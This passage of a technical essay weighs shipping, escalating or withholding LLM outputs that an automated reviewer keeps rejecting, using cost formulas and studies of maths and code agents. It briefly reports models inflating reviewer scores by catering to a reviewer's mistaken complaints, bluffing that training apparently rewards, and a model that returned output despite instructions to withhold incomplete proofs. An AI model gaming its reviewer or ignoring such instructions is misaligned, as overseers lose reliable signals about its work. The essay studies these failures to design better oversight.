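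*L* normally includes only the company's own losses, so it can leave out harm to third parties. A letter that includes another customer's address may cost the company very little and put that customer in danger. The company can add that customer's loss to *L*, but even an accurate total would still allow it to expose a few people to save many others a phone call. People who get no benefit from the letter have good reason to object, so a hard rule against releasing other people's data is easier to defend. Averages can also hide which customers the errors affect. Madras and colleagues warn that if the person who takes over is biased against a group, passing that group's cases to them more often makes the whole system less fair. To detect this, the company has to calculate *p* and *m* separately for different groups of customers.

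Samples can easily miss losses that are rare but very large. Suppose one bad letter in 1,000 leads to a $20,000 legal claim. That adds $20 to the average loss, a large part of the company's $50, but an audit that found 64 bad letters would almost certainly include no such case. Even after 3,000 bad letters without a claim, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A cap limits the damage even if nobody knows the rate. For example, the company could bar unapproved letters from promising more than $200 and have the program stop shipping them after ten complaints in a day.

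Each time a cap or hard rule stops a good letter, the company still pays *w* or *h*, and a long list of rules can leave customers with few answers. The company should count how often each rule applies and have somebody read a sample of the letters it stopped.

Sometimes nobody can estimate the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that this is common in practice and limits the share of unanswered cases instead. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) study two targets that can be used instead of costs. A builder can set the highest acceptable error rate and release as many outputs as possible within it, or fix the share of cases to answer and make as few errors as possible. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on the expected loss. Choosing a target therefore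 still implies a cost for mistakes. A company that withholds every output with more than a 10% chance of error is acting as though a bad output costs ten times as much as no output.

A range for each estimate is often enough to make the choice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on. The audit put *p* for unresolved letters between 54% and 73%, and escalating is cheapest across that whole range, so a larger sample wouldn't change the decision. With *p* at 64%, escalating is also cheapest for any *L* between about $14 and $187, so managers don't need to agree on whether a bad letter costs $30 or $100.

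### Blocking and advisory criteria

The company's $50 is an average over very different faults. A letter with a stiff tone may cost a few dollars in goodwill, while one that discloses private data may cost thousands. If the reviewer returns only "rejected", the company has to treat both letters alike. If the reviewer reports which criteria each letter failed, the program can choose whether to ship, escalate or withhold each one.

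A letter must pass every *blocking* criterion before release, while an *advisory* criterion produces a comment but doesn't prevent release. The builder can sort the criteria by applying the cost rule to a letter that fails only one of them. The table uses invented figures, with *w*, *h* and *m* as before.

| Complaint | Chance it is right | Loss if it is right | Ship | Escalate | Withhold | Type |
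|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tone is stiff | 50% | $4 | $2 | $8.20 | $20 | Advisory |
| The appointment date is wrong | 70% | $60 | $42 | $12.20 | $20 | Blocking: escalate |
| The letter contains another customer's details | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 | $108 | $20 | Blocking: withhold |

Withholding is the cheapest choice for the data complaint because an employee would miss one bad letter in ten, and each miss would cost $2,000. Escalating would be cheaper only if the employee caught about 99% of such letters.

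The program applies these labels when the loop ends without approval:

```
if a "withhold" criterion failed:
    withhold
else if an "escalate" criterion failed:
    escalate
else:
    ship, status "shipped_with_advice"
```

The builder should write the labels into the pipeline's code rather than let the reviewer assign them, because the reviewer has no information about the company's costs. The generator can still receive every complaint while revisions remain. In the Anthropic code example, the reviewer sent back a correct program because it lacked documentation. An advisory label on documentation would have let the program through.

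Several minor faults can together justify escalating a letter. With the company's figures, an employee's review is worth its cost once the total expected loss from the complaints reaches about $8.90. Five complaints like the one about tone add up to an expected loss of $10, so the program should escalate a letter with that many, even though each one is advisory.

One blocking criterion should cover letters unlike any in the audit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity rejection*, where a model can't reliably tell which answer is right, from *novelty rejection*, where a case differs too much from the training examples. The company's 64% comes from ordinary letters and may be quite wrong for, say, the first letter about a customer's death. A program can compare new requests with past ones and escalate any that resemble none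 of them, even if the reviewer has approved the reply.

### Four cases

The same formula gives different answers for different kinds of work. The figures below are again invented, and a builder should replace them.

| Case | *p* | *L* | *w* | *h* | *m* | Ship | Escalate | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for a colleague | 0.64 | $5 | $15 | $8 | 0.10 | **$3.20** | $8.32 | $15 |
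| Code change behind tests | 0.50 | $20 | $100 | $25 | 0.20 | **$10** | $27 | $100 |
| Medical advice | 0.30 | $5,000 | $200 | $60 | 0.05 | $1,500 | **$135** | $200 |
| Irreversible action | 0.05 | $100,000 | $50 | $40 | 0.05 | $5,000 | $290 | **$50** |

A colleague who asked for a first draft expects to edit it, so a bad one wastes only a few minutes. Having somebody else check it first would duplicate work the colleague will do anyway. This holds only if the colleague knows that the reviewer rejected the draft. If they forward it to a customer unread, *L* is the loss from sending a customer a bad letter.

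For a code change, shipping means passing it to the automated tests. *L* is low because the tests stop most faulty changes and the team can quickly undo one that gets through. Passing the tests also lowers *p*. If the tests pass every good change and 20% of the bad ones, a change that was 50% likely to be bad is about 17% likely to be bad after passing. This doesn't apply to faults the tests don't cover. If the reviewer's complaint is about a security hole that the tests don't check for, *L* could be $10,000. Shipping would then cost $5,000 and escalating $1,025, so the team should leave the old code in place, which costs $100.

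Medical advice should go to a clinician even when the chance of error is small. With these figures, shipping beats escalating only if *p* is below about 1.3%. But escalating beats withholding only because the clinician catches 95% of the bad answers. If the clinician missed 20% of them, escalating would cost $360. The pipeline should also use very different values of *w* for chest pain and hay fever, because a patient with chest pain can't wait as safely.

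Delaying an irreversible action, such as deleting an old database, does little harm, but a mistake may be ruinous. Shipping is better than withholding only if *p* is below one in 2,000. To show that a reviewer was that reliable, the company would have to check about 6,000 comparable actions and find no mistakes. Very few builders can do that, so a hard rule against unapproved irreversible actions gives the same result as the calculation and is much easier to apply.

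The agent can often take a reversible action instead. If it archives the database for 30 days, and somebody would notice within that time that the database was still needed, a mistake might cost $200. At the same 5% chance of error, shipping would then cost $10 on average, less than either withholding or a review. The program should still ask a person before it empties the archive.

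## Ship an unapproved output: which draft, and with what warning

Shipping can be the option that takes the least work for a draft that a colleague will edit, a code change that still has to pass automated tests, or a letter with only minor complaints. Some pipelines ship every unresolved item. *LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for writing literature reviews that moves on after three rounds even if its reviewer still has not approved the draft.

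A pipeline that allows three revisions ends up with four rejected drafts, and it doesn't have to ship the last one. The last draft has had the most corrections, but each revision may also have damaged something that was already right.

### What revision can damage

Revision can raise a model's overall accuracy while making many of its right answers wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models reconsider their answers without outside feedback. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 right ones, or 19% of those it had started with. Its accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions about a text, revision lowered the accuracy of 20 of the 28 models tested.

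Revision can spoil more of a strong generator's answers, because more of them are right to begin with. Suppose 95% are right, and a revision fixes 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones. Accuracy falls by almost one percentage point, because the fixes add 2 points and the spoiled answers subtract nearly 3.

Damage can build up over several rounds. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), a comparison of open-ended and multiple-choice answers, reports that open-ended answers improved quickly at first, but then the rate of changes from right to wrong rose. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into several files and merging them again. After 20 edits, even the three best models had corrupted about 25% of the content on average,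 mostly through a few severe errors. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models preserved. These edits were much bigger than correcting a date, and newer models may do better. But nothing in the documents marked the errors, so a program should compare each revision with the previous draft and flag any changed name, date or amount that the reviewer hadn't complained about.

In other experiments, revision helped. One revision guided by a model reviewer raised the average score from a separate grader in all eight settings tested in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The result can depend on the generator. When coding agents revised their own research papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Codex's score rose by an average of 1.5 points a round, while Claude Code's did not improve on average and fell in 23% of rounds.

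Revision can improve outputs on average and still make some of them worse. In the mental-health experiment by Kim and colleagues, a clinician on the research team compared 48 replies before and after revision. Thirty had improved, eight were about the same and ten were worse. Some revised replies had replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which gave the client less opportunity to talk.

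### Smoother text with the same faults

Reviewer-driven revision did little for the machine-written papers studied by Oh and colleagues. They compared the papers with human-written ones on six measures of weak reasoning and added up the differences, so zero would match the human average. The original papers scored 1.78. Three rounds of review and revision lowered the total to 1.48, but an agent told only to improve the paper, without a reviewer, reached 1.40. When the editing model was told which faults to fix, it overcorrected and the total rose to 2.31. In one paper, it removed a repeated sentence along with four citations that the argument needed. The editing model was small, and a stronger one might have made better use of the feedback.

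Revision can also make texts more alike. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), two models rewrote 60 conference papers. The rewriting raised the papers' scores from AI reviewers and made their abstracts and introductions more similar. Many of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the results didn't support. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial rewriting raised the AI reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. Letters can also become more alike if each revision adds polite general phrases and removes a detail the customer asked about.

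### Security faults that grow over rounds

Repeated revision can measurably damage code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten programs that had no known vulnerabilities and had GPT-4o revise them ten times under each of four kinds of instruction. The average number of vulnerabilities was 2.1 after the first revision and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 38 for requests for better security.

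*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found that 43.7% of GPT-4o's revision runs ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. For three other models, the figure was between 4% and 11%, but that count included only serious vulnerabilities. The researchers then added a scanner that rejected any revision that introduced a known dangerous pattern. By the scanner's count, no run got worse. However, a separate AI reviewer found that hidden security faults had increased by the end of 20.8% of runs with the scanner, compared with 12.5% without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the scanner clearly missed a lot. In one case, the user asked for simpler code and the model deleted a function that checked users' input. The deletion matched none of the scanner's patterns.

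These experiments mostly asked for general improvements or new features, whereas a reviewer in a loop usually asks for specific repairs. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), security feedback made code safer by 6.0 percentage points in the first round, 1.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third, although later rounds sometimes undid earlier repairs. Building on earlier code is riskier. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), coding agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and the code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs. A pipeline should therefore rerun every test on every draft, including those an earlier draft passed.

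### Why the highest score is a poor guide

Donghwan Kim (2026) tested several ways of choosing a draft in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*. A model converted pictures of tables into web-page code, then revised the code seven times with the same model as reviewer. Kim scored each draft from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the correct code. The figures below are average changes from the first draft.

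| Draft chosen | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest reviewer score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Truly best, chosen with the answer key | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Revision produced better drafts, but the reviewer's scores were a poor way to find them. On the financial tables, shipping the first draft beat every other method that didn't need the answer key. The reviewer often gave different drafts the same score, and choosing the latest of the tied drafts lowered the result to −0.018. The study shows that a builder needs evidence before replacing the first draft with a later one, but it used one small generator on one kind of task, so it doesn't prove that first drafts are usually best.

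Picking the draft with the highest score favours drafts that the reviewer overrated by chance. Suppose four drafts all deserve a 6, and the reviewer's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the four scores will average about 7. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes how choosing among outputs by score can exploit a reviewer's mistakes even though no model is being trained.

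The problem is worse if the same reviewer guided the revisions. The generator wrote the later drafts to satisfy that reviewer, even where its complaints were unfounded, and this can inflate scores, as it did for the college essays in the self-refinement experiment. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer guided four rounds of revision on patent drafts, and its average score for one version of the generator rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10. The reviewer scored 22 drafts an average of 1.85 points higher than a patent attorney did. Its scores correlated fairly well with the attorney's on figure quality (0.83) but poorly on whether a draft was ready to file (0.21), which is what someone deciding whether to ship it needs to know.

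### Compare the drafts with a fresh reviewer

A fresh reviewer should see the task, the criteria and two drafts, but no earlier scores, complaints or round numbers. Models can favour a text because it comes first or second, so the program should show the drafts in random order and then repeat the comparison with the order reversed. If the reviewer prefers a different draft the second time, the program should record a tie.

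Kim cites an experiment by Landesberg in which choosing by score achieved 21% of the possible improvement and direct comparison achieved 61%. In Kim's own results, however, direct comparison didn't reliably beat a random choice on both sets of tables. When models from other companies rescored some of the financial tables, the drafts they scored highest were still worse on average than the first drafts. A fresh reviewer isn't influenced by the earlier conversation, but it may miss the same errors as the old one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) grades revisions with a program that checks answers or formal requirements instead of a second model. If the feedback model and the grading model made the same errors, a revision that catered to those errors would look like an improvement.

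*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports that papers also improved over several rounds when judged by a separate reviewer that gave the generator no feedback. This makes it less likely that the generator had only learned to score well with its own reviewer. The main reviewer's average rose from 5.37 to 6.53, but the second figure uses each paper's best-scoring revision, so some of the gain is luck.

The company can test rules for choosing a draft on letters from its audit. Experts judge all four drafts of each letter without knowing their order, and the company checks which rule picks good drafts most often.

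### Count blocking faults first

Until it has those results, the company should choose the draft with the fewest blocking faults. Here is an invented history for one letter about an appointment:

| Draft | Score | Blocking complaint | Advisory complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Wrong date | Stiff tone |
| 1 | 7 | None | Stiff tone |
| 2 | 7 | None | Stiff tone, too long |
| 3 | 8 | Promises a refund | None |

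Draft 3 is the latest and has the highest score, but it promises a refund that the company won't pay. Draft 1 has no blocking faults and fewer advisory faults than draft 2, so it can be sent. If the program checked only draft 3, it would escalate the letter for an $8 review. It should therefore choose a draft before deciding whether to send the letter or escalate it.

A complaint should stay open until the passage it refers to changes. Otherwise the program may pick a draft because the reviewer missed a fault it had caught earlier. The program should also leave out any draft the reviewer never read, which may include the last revision. If two drafts have equally serious open faults, a fresh reviewer can compare them. If it has no clear preference, the program should ship the earlier draft.

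### What to send with the draft

The draft needs its terminal status, so that other programs can tell it apart from approved work. A person needs the open objections in plain words and the number of rounds. For example, a colleague might receive this note:

> The automated reviewer still rejected this letter after three revisions because the second paragraph gives the appointment as 12 May, while the booking system shows 14 May. Please check the date before sending.

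The note shows the colleague what to check and where, unlike a label such as "limit_reached" or "may contain errors". The objections must also be about the draft that ships, so if the program goes back to draft 1, it has to attach the complaints about draft 1. The colleague can see from the number of rounds that the pipeline has already tried to fix the problem, so sending the letter through again is unlikely to help.

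People often ignore warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a field study of web browsers, found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. The difference suggests that a warning's design affects whether people heed it, although the browsers' users may also have differed. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, though some of those overrides were justified. Neither paper measured warnings on rejected AI drafts.

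The company can measure this by planting a wrong date in each of a hundred test drafts, half with a general warning and half with the specific objection, and counting how many dates its employees correct in each half. The result affects the choice of exit. In the earlier example, a bad draft cost $5 if a colleague edited it. If the colleague forwards it unread, it costs $50, like any other bad letter. If one colleague in five forwards it unread, the average loss from a bad draft rises to $14. With a 64% chance that the draft is bad, shipping then costs $8.96, slightly more than escalating, which costs $8 for the review plus about 90 cents for the bad drafts that the review misses.

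A warning is much less useful to a customer, who usually can't check the booking system or the refund policy. If the reviewer objects only to a letter's tone and the company sends it anyway, the company should record the objection internally and leave it out of the letter.

### Limit the release

A *draft state* lets somebody read and edit an output but stops programs from treating it as finished. The letter could go to the colleague's drafts folder, and the mailing program could block sending until the colleague has dealt with each objection. A single "send anyway" button would be simpler, but it would make it easier to send the letter without reading the objections.

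A team can release a code change to a few users and return to the old version if something goes wrong. During revision, Chen and colleagues' full system tests each new version, scans it for vulnerabilities, limits the size of the change and checks that important protective functions are still there. If a step keeps failing, the system restores the last safe version. Hidden security faults increased in only 2.1% of its runs. After release, restoring the old code doesn't recover data that has already leaked, so the team should also limit what the new version can access.

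A pipeline can also ship only the approved parts. In Oh and colleagues' system, a second model checks every changed paragraph against the original paper and the experiment's records, keeps the supported changes and reverses the others. After up to three rounds, the total distance from human papers was 0.52, compared with 1.48 after ordinary review. Without that check, 23% of rounds broke a rule such as preserving the paper's numbers and citations.

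Removing the rejected part works best if the remaining parts can stand alone. A market report with nine approved chapters can go out with a note that the tenth is missing. But a letter that confirms a cancellation and leaves out the fee would mislead the customer, even if every remaining sentence were true. The reviewer should therefore read the shortened version as a new draft.

### When to ship despite the objections

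The best argument for shipping is that a reviewer can keep objecting forever while somebody waits, even when the output is good, as it was in 45 of the company's unresolved letters. A customer who needs an appointment date today isn't helped by a better-written letter next week. The person who asked for the work may also know things the reviewer doesn't. For example, a colleague who knows that the customer asked for an unusual date can see at once that an objection to it is wrong.

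The main argument against shipping is that the warning may not stay with the text. A colleague may paste a rejected letter into an email without the note, another program may ignore the letter's status, or a model summarising a rejected report may leave out the objections. The next reader then has no reason to doubt the text, and may be the one who suffers if it is wrong.

Shipping is easiest to defend if the recipient can check the reviewer's objections and controls what happens to the draft next. If other people can receive the draft without its warning, the company should set *L* to the loss from a bad output shipped without a warning.

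## Withhold the output and account for what is lost

A company can withhold unresolved items that are too risky to ship and that no person can review in time. If it withholds all 125 unresolved letters, it sends the other 875, so its *coverage* (the share of tasks for which the pipeline returns an output) is 87.5%. Of the letters it sends, 855 are good, so its *conditional accuracy* (the share of returned outputs that are correct) is 97.7%. Shipping everything would give a coverage of 100% and a conditional accuracy of 90%. Withholding protects customers from 80 bad letters but also holds back 45 good ones, which the company won't discover unless it keeps count.

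### A mathematics agent that can return no answer

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia can withhold its output when its proofs fail review. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes its three parts, all of which call a Gemini model. A generator writes a proof in ordinary language, a verifier checks it, and a reviser repairs it. A flowchart in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows that the verifier releases a correct proof, passes one that needs minor fixes to the reviser, and sends a critically flawed one back to the generator, which starts again. The loop stops when the verifier approves a proof or the attempts reach a preset limit, at which point Aletheia can report that it found no solution.

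Feng and colleagues made verification a separate step because the model, when it read the finished proof without its earlier reasoning, could recognise flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest the model may miss these flaws because training rewards bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a false conclusion look better supported than it is.

Aletheia answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, with 98.3% accuracy on those it answered. That figure must include partial marks, since one wrong answer in 29 would lower it to 96.6%. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with accuracy above 82% on those. A chart by Luong and Mirrokni puts Aletheia's overall score on the exercises at about 46%, while Deep Think, its underlying model, scored about 38% at its largest computing budget. Aletheia scored higher even though it withheld more than 40% of its answers,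 because its loop found enough extra solutions to make up for any correct ones it held back.

Aletheia then attempted FirstProof, a set of ten questions released in February 2026 and drawn from mathematicians' own unpublished research. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent, A and B, on different base models. Both versions answered the same six questions, and experts judged the answers.

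| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No output | No output |

Google DeepMind counts six problems as solved by taking the better of the answers from versions A and B, which the researchers chose using their own expertise. A user with only one version would have received four correct answers out of six from A, or five from B.

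All three bad answers had passed two reviews, first by Aletheia's own verifier and then by Deep Think, which the researchers used for a final check. Deep Think rejected another answer, version B's attempt at Problem 3, but it passed version B's misreading and version A's inadequate proof unchanged. It rated the flawed proof of Problem 7 as fixable and released a revision that was still flawed. Problem 7 also took about ten times as much computing as any earlier problem Aletheia had worked on, partly because the verifier kept rejecting the drafts. As in the letter pipeline, an approval that comes after many rejections deserves extra suspicion.

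Feng and colleagues defend the four missing answers by arguing that expert time is scarce. They expect many mathematicians to prefer an agent that solves fewer problems if more of its answers can be trusted. That preference is reasonable for someone who has to spend days checking each proof, but it doesn't apply to a customer waiting for an appointment date.

### Approval means less when the tasks are harder

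In December 2025, an earlier version of Aletheia attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The verifier approved 212 answers and the system withheld the other 488. Feng, Trinh and colleagues had mathematicians grade the approved answers (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Twelve were too ambiguous to mark. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

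The verifier didn't have to be unusually lenient to produce this result. If none of the 488 withheld answers was correct, the system failed to solve 625 of the problems it could be marked on, and the verifier approved wrong answers to 137 of them, or 22%. If some withheld answers were correct, the rate was higher. The letter company's reviewer approves a similar share of bad letters, but most of the letters it reviews are good, whereas few of the Erdős answers were correct. A builder who measures conditional accuracy on ordinary work should expect it to fall on harder work, even if the reviewer is just as strict.

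The 50 answers that were correct but beside the point are a separate problem. Feng and colleagues found that when a question was ambiguous, the model tended to answer the easiest reading. A reviewer that accepts the same reading will approve the proof. The equivalent in the letter pipeline is a polite, accurate letter about a refund that the customer didn't ask for. To catch this, the reviewer should write down what the customer wants, using only the customer's message, then compare the letter with it.

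Withholding still saved a lot of work, because the mathematicians had 212 answers to read instead of 700. A quick first pass, mostly by people outside the relevant specialities, cut these to 27 by 21 December. The longest step was checking whether the remaining answers addressed the intended problem and whether somebody had already published a solution. That step and later advice from outside experts reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five, and a recount then reduced it to four. The researchers graded only what the verifier had approved, so nobody knows how many of the 488 withheld answers were correct.

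The timeline in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists Aletheia under February and continues with much harder problems. On 1 August, for instance, OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with certificates from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. A Lean certificate is much stronger evidence than a language model's approval because it establishes that the proof is valid. But it does not establish that the formal statement matches the intended question, so it would not have caught the 50 answers that failed to address that question.

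### Why one number rewards the wrong default

Conditional accuracy alone rewards a pipeline for withholding too much. A system that answered only the easiest question in a test, and got it right, would score 100%. Coverage alone rewards shipping everything, as does ordinary accuracy, which counts a withheld answer as wrong, so a guess can only improve the score. A builder who chooses a default by any one of these measures may replace a pipeline with a worse one.

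An experiment in *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) lets us compare several points between the extremes. The system, also called Theoria, has one model answer a question and another rewrite the answer as a series of small steps. Each step must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the question, and reviewers check each one separately. A further model sets aside pedantic objections. If a real objection remains, the system tries to repair the steps or asks for a new answer, up to a limit. It then certifies the answer or declines to give one.

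Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions with known answers. They also tested a simpler method, in which a model read each answer as a whole and could abstain if it was unsure. The last two columns of the table show the total loss if each missing answer costs $20, as it does for the letter company, and each wrong answer costs $50 or $500.

| Method | Answers returned | Coverage | Correct | Conditional accuracy | Loss at $50 an error | Loss at $500 an error |
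|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return every answer | 185 | 100% | 155 | 83.8% | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| One reviewer that may abstain | 148 | 80.0% | 134 | 90.5% | **$1,440** | $7,740 |
| Theoria | 105 | 56.8% | 96 | 91.4% | $2,050 | $6,100 |
| Return only if three methods agree | 67 | 36.2% | 65 | 97.0% | $2,460 | **$3,360** |

The methods in the last row are Theoria and two models that scored each answer as a whole. Requiring all three to agree gives the highest conditional accuracy. It loses the most money at the letter company's costs, but the least if an error costs $500.

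The single reviewer returned 43 more answers than Theoria, of which 38 were correct, so Theoria's lower coverage is worthwhile only if an error is at least about nine times as bad as no answer. When Saldivar and Slivinski had models score whole answers and kept the 105 with the highest scores, 97 or 98 were correct, slightly more than Theoria's 96. They acknowledge that precision alone doesn't justify their system. But Theoria leaves a record of each step that a person can check. It also caught 91% of the hidden assumptions that the researchers had planted in proofs, compared with 63% for reviewers that read the whole proof. The answer key may also be wrong in places, since independent graders found the certified answer defensible in all nine cases where it differed from the key.

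The original model had answered 58 of the 80 declined questions correctly and 22 wrongly. At $50 an error, shipping those 80 answers would have cost $1,100, while withholding them would have cost $1,600. Elsewhere the paper reports that 42.5% of declined answers were wrong, which would be 34 of the 80. Shipping them would then cost $1,700, slightly more than withholding them. A builder choosing between the two defaults needs a good estimate of the error rate among withheld items, because the error rate for the whole pipeline is a poor guide to it.

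### Good work that never passes

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reviewer can hold back work that experts want. In the ProofCouncil harness, an author model writes a proof and a critic model reviews it. The loop ends when the critic accepts the proof or when the rounds, money or time run out. The critic normally keeps its conversation from earlier rounds, but a proof counts as accepted only if a fresh critic without that history also approves it.

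*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round of FirstProof, in which expert referees graded four systems on ten new problems. One of the systems, ProofCouncil, had the best result, with six solutions judged correct or in need of only minor revision. The rules required an output for every problem, so ProofCouncil also had to submit work that its own critic had rejected. The referees' grades for that work are rare evidence of what withholding it would have done.

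Withholding would have been right on Problem 10. The usual critic accepted a draft seven times, but a fresh critic rejected all seven, and the referees found that the proof needed major revision. On Problem 8, the critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected because it relied on a technical claim that none of its references supported. On Problem 3, the critic rejected the work at every stage, so a strict rule against releasing unresolved work would have discarded a result that the referees judged correct and new.

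The critic's objection to the Problem 3 output may have been fair by the critic's own standard. The problem asked for every value of a probability *p* for which a certain inequality always holds. The mathematicians who set it had proved the inequality only for extremely small values and expected a full answer to be very hard. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for most values above one third and proved the inequality for some values below it. If the critic required a complete answer, no number of revisions would have been enough.

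A pipeline can avoid this by allowing a partial answer as a separate kind of output. Huang and Yang instruct the model in their pipeline not to guess and to present only significant partial results that it can prove. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) includes a prompt for the strongest partial result and the exact gap that remains. In the letter pipeline, the company could confirm a cancellation and state that the fee is still undecided. The reviewer then only has to check that the partial answer is correct and its limits are clear.

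Mathematicians gave ProofCouncil 30 of their own open problems and often found its partial work useful. Of the 21 outputs they had reviewed, five were complete solutions, two were promising, and eight others contained useful progress. The reviewers found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem, although two outputs had solved an easier version of it.

Telling a model to withhold its output is less reliable than having a program withhold it. For the same round of FirstProof, OpenAI supplied a prompt that told ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof. The model returned output for all ten problems, but Schmitt and colleagues counted four successes among the nine problems on which they compared the two systems.

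A stricter reviewer can hold back even more good work. In three runs, Sun's step-by-step reviewer failed to validate Aletheia's correct proof of Problem 7 from the first round of FirstProof. If that reviewer had controlled what was released, neither version of Aletheia would have delivered a correct answer to the problem.

### Dropped items in training data

Pipelines that make training data usually withhold a rejected output by dropping the item. Hard items fail more often than easy ones, so the remaining dataset underrepresents hard items.

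*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) documents this in an early dataset of mathematics problems and solutions. The dataset's makers had asked a model to solve each problem several times and kept only the solutions with the right final answer. They got no new solutions for 51.1% of the problems at the hardest level. That level was the largest in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the new solutions. Current models are much stronger than the ones that made such datasets in 2024, but the same loss occurs at whatever level of difficulty they start to fail.

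Suppose a company wants to train a model on 500 easy and 500 hard problems. Its generator solves an easy problem in 80% of attempts and a hard one in 10%. The reviewer accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. The second and third columns show what the company keeps after four attempts at every problem, and the last column shows the result of 32 attempts at each hard one.

| | Easy, 4 attempts | Hard, 4 attempts | Hard, 32 attempts |
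|---|---|---|---|
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Correct solutions kept | 1,600 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Wrong solutions kept | 20 | 90 | 720 |
| Share of kept solutions that are wrong | 1% | 31% | 31% |
| Problems with no correct solution | 1 | 328 | 17 |

Hard problems make up half of the collection, but with four attempts per problem they yield only 11% of the correct solutions, and about two thirds of them have no correct solution at all. A model trained on this data therefore gets much more practice on easier problems that the generator could already solve than on hard ones.

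Making more attempts at harder problems restores the balance. Tong and colleagues either sampled until every problem had the same number of correct solutions or collected more solutions for harder problems. They capped the number of attempts to stop the search on problems the model couldn't solve. Models trained on the resulting data did better across six mathematics tests than models trained on data from an equal number of attempts at each problem, and a small open model was enough to generate the data.

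The last column of the table also shows that, even with extra attempts, nearly a third of the solutions to hard problems are wrong, and there are now eight times as many of them. Tong and colleagues could check against the correct final answers, which limits this problem, although a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A company without an answer key should use a stricter reviewer for the hard items or have experts read a sample before adding them to the dataset.

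*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer pipeline with an explicit rule for items that its reviewers can't settle. The pipeline labelled proofs to train a better reviewer. For each proof, a model wrote several independent reviews, and further checks tested whether the faults it reported were real. If enough of the reviews with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no check confirmed any fault, it received full marks. The pipeline discarded the remaining proofs, for which the evidence was mixed, or sent them to human experts.

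In the last two rounds of training, the automated procedure replaced human labelling entirely, which implies that unsettled proofs were dropped from the dataset. Shao and colleagues found good agreement between the automatic labels and expert judgement, but they can't tell from labelled proofs what the reviewer would have learned from the missing ones. Proofs that reviewers disagree on are probably among the most useful examples for training a better reviewer. A builder with a limited budget for experts should spend it on these proofs before paying for second opinions on settled cases.

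The letter company would face the same distortion if it trained a new generator on approved letters. Suppose refund refusals are 100 of its 1,000 daily letters and the reviewer rejects half of them. Refusals would then make up only 50 of the 875 approved letters, or 5.7% instead of 10%. The new generator would be trained on fewer examples of the letters that were hardest to get approved, and only on those that suited the reviewer. The company can correct the proportions by having an employee write or repair a few refusals each week and adding them to the training data.

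### Keep the rejected drafts in a queue

A pipeline that withholds an item should move it to a separate queue instead of deleting it. Each entry should include the original request, every draft, the reviewer's complaint about each draft, the terminal status and the model versions. The mailing program shouldn't be able to read this queue, so that nobody sends a rejected letter by mistake. Letters contain personal information, so the company should also set a date for deleting them.

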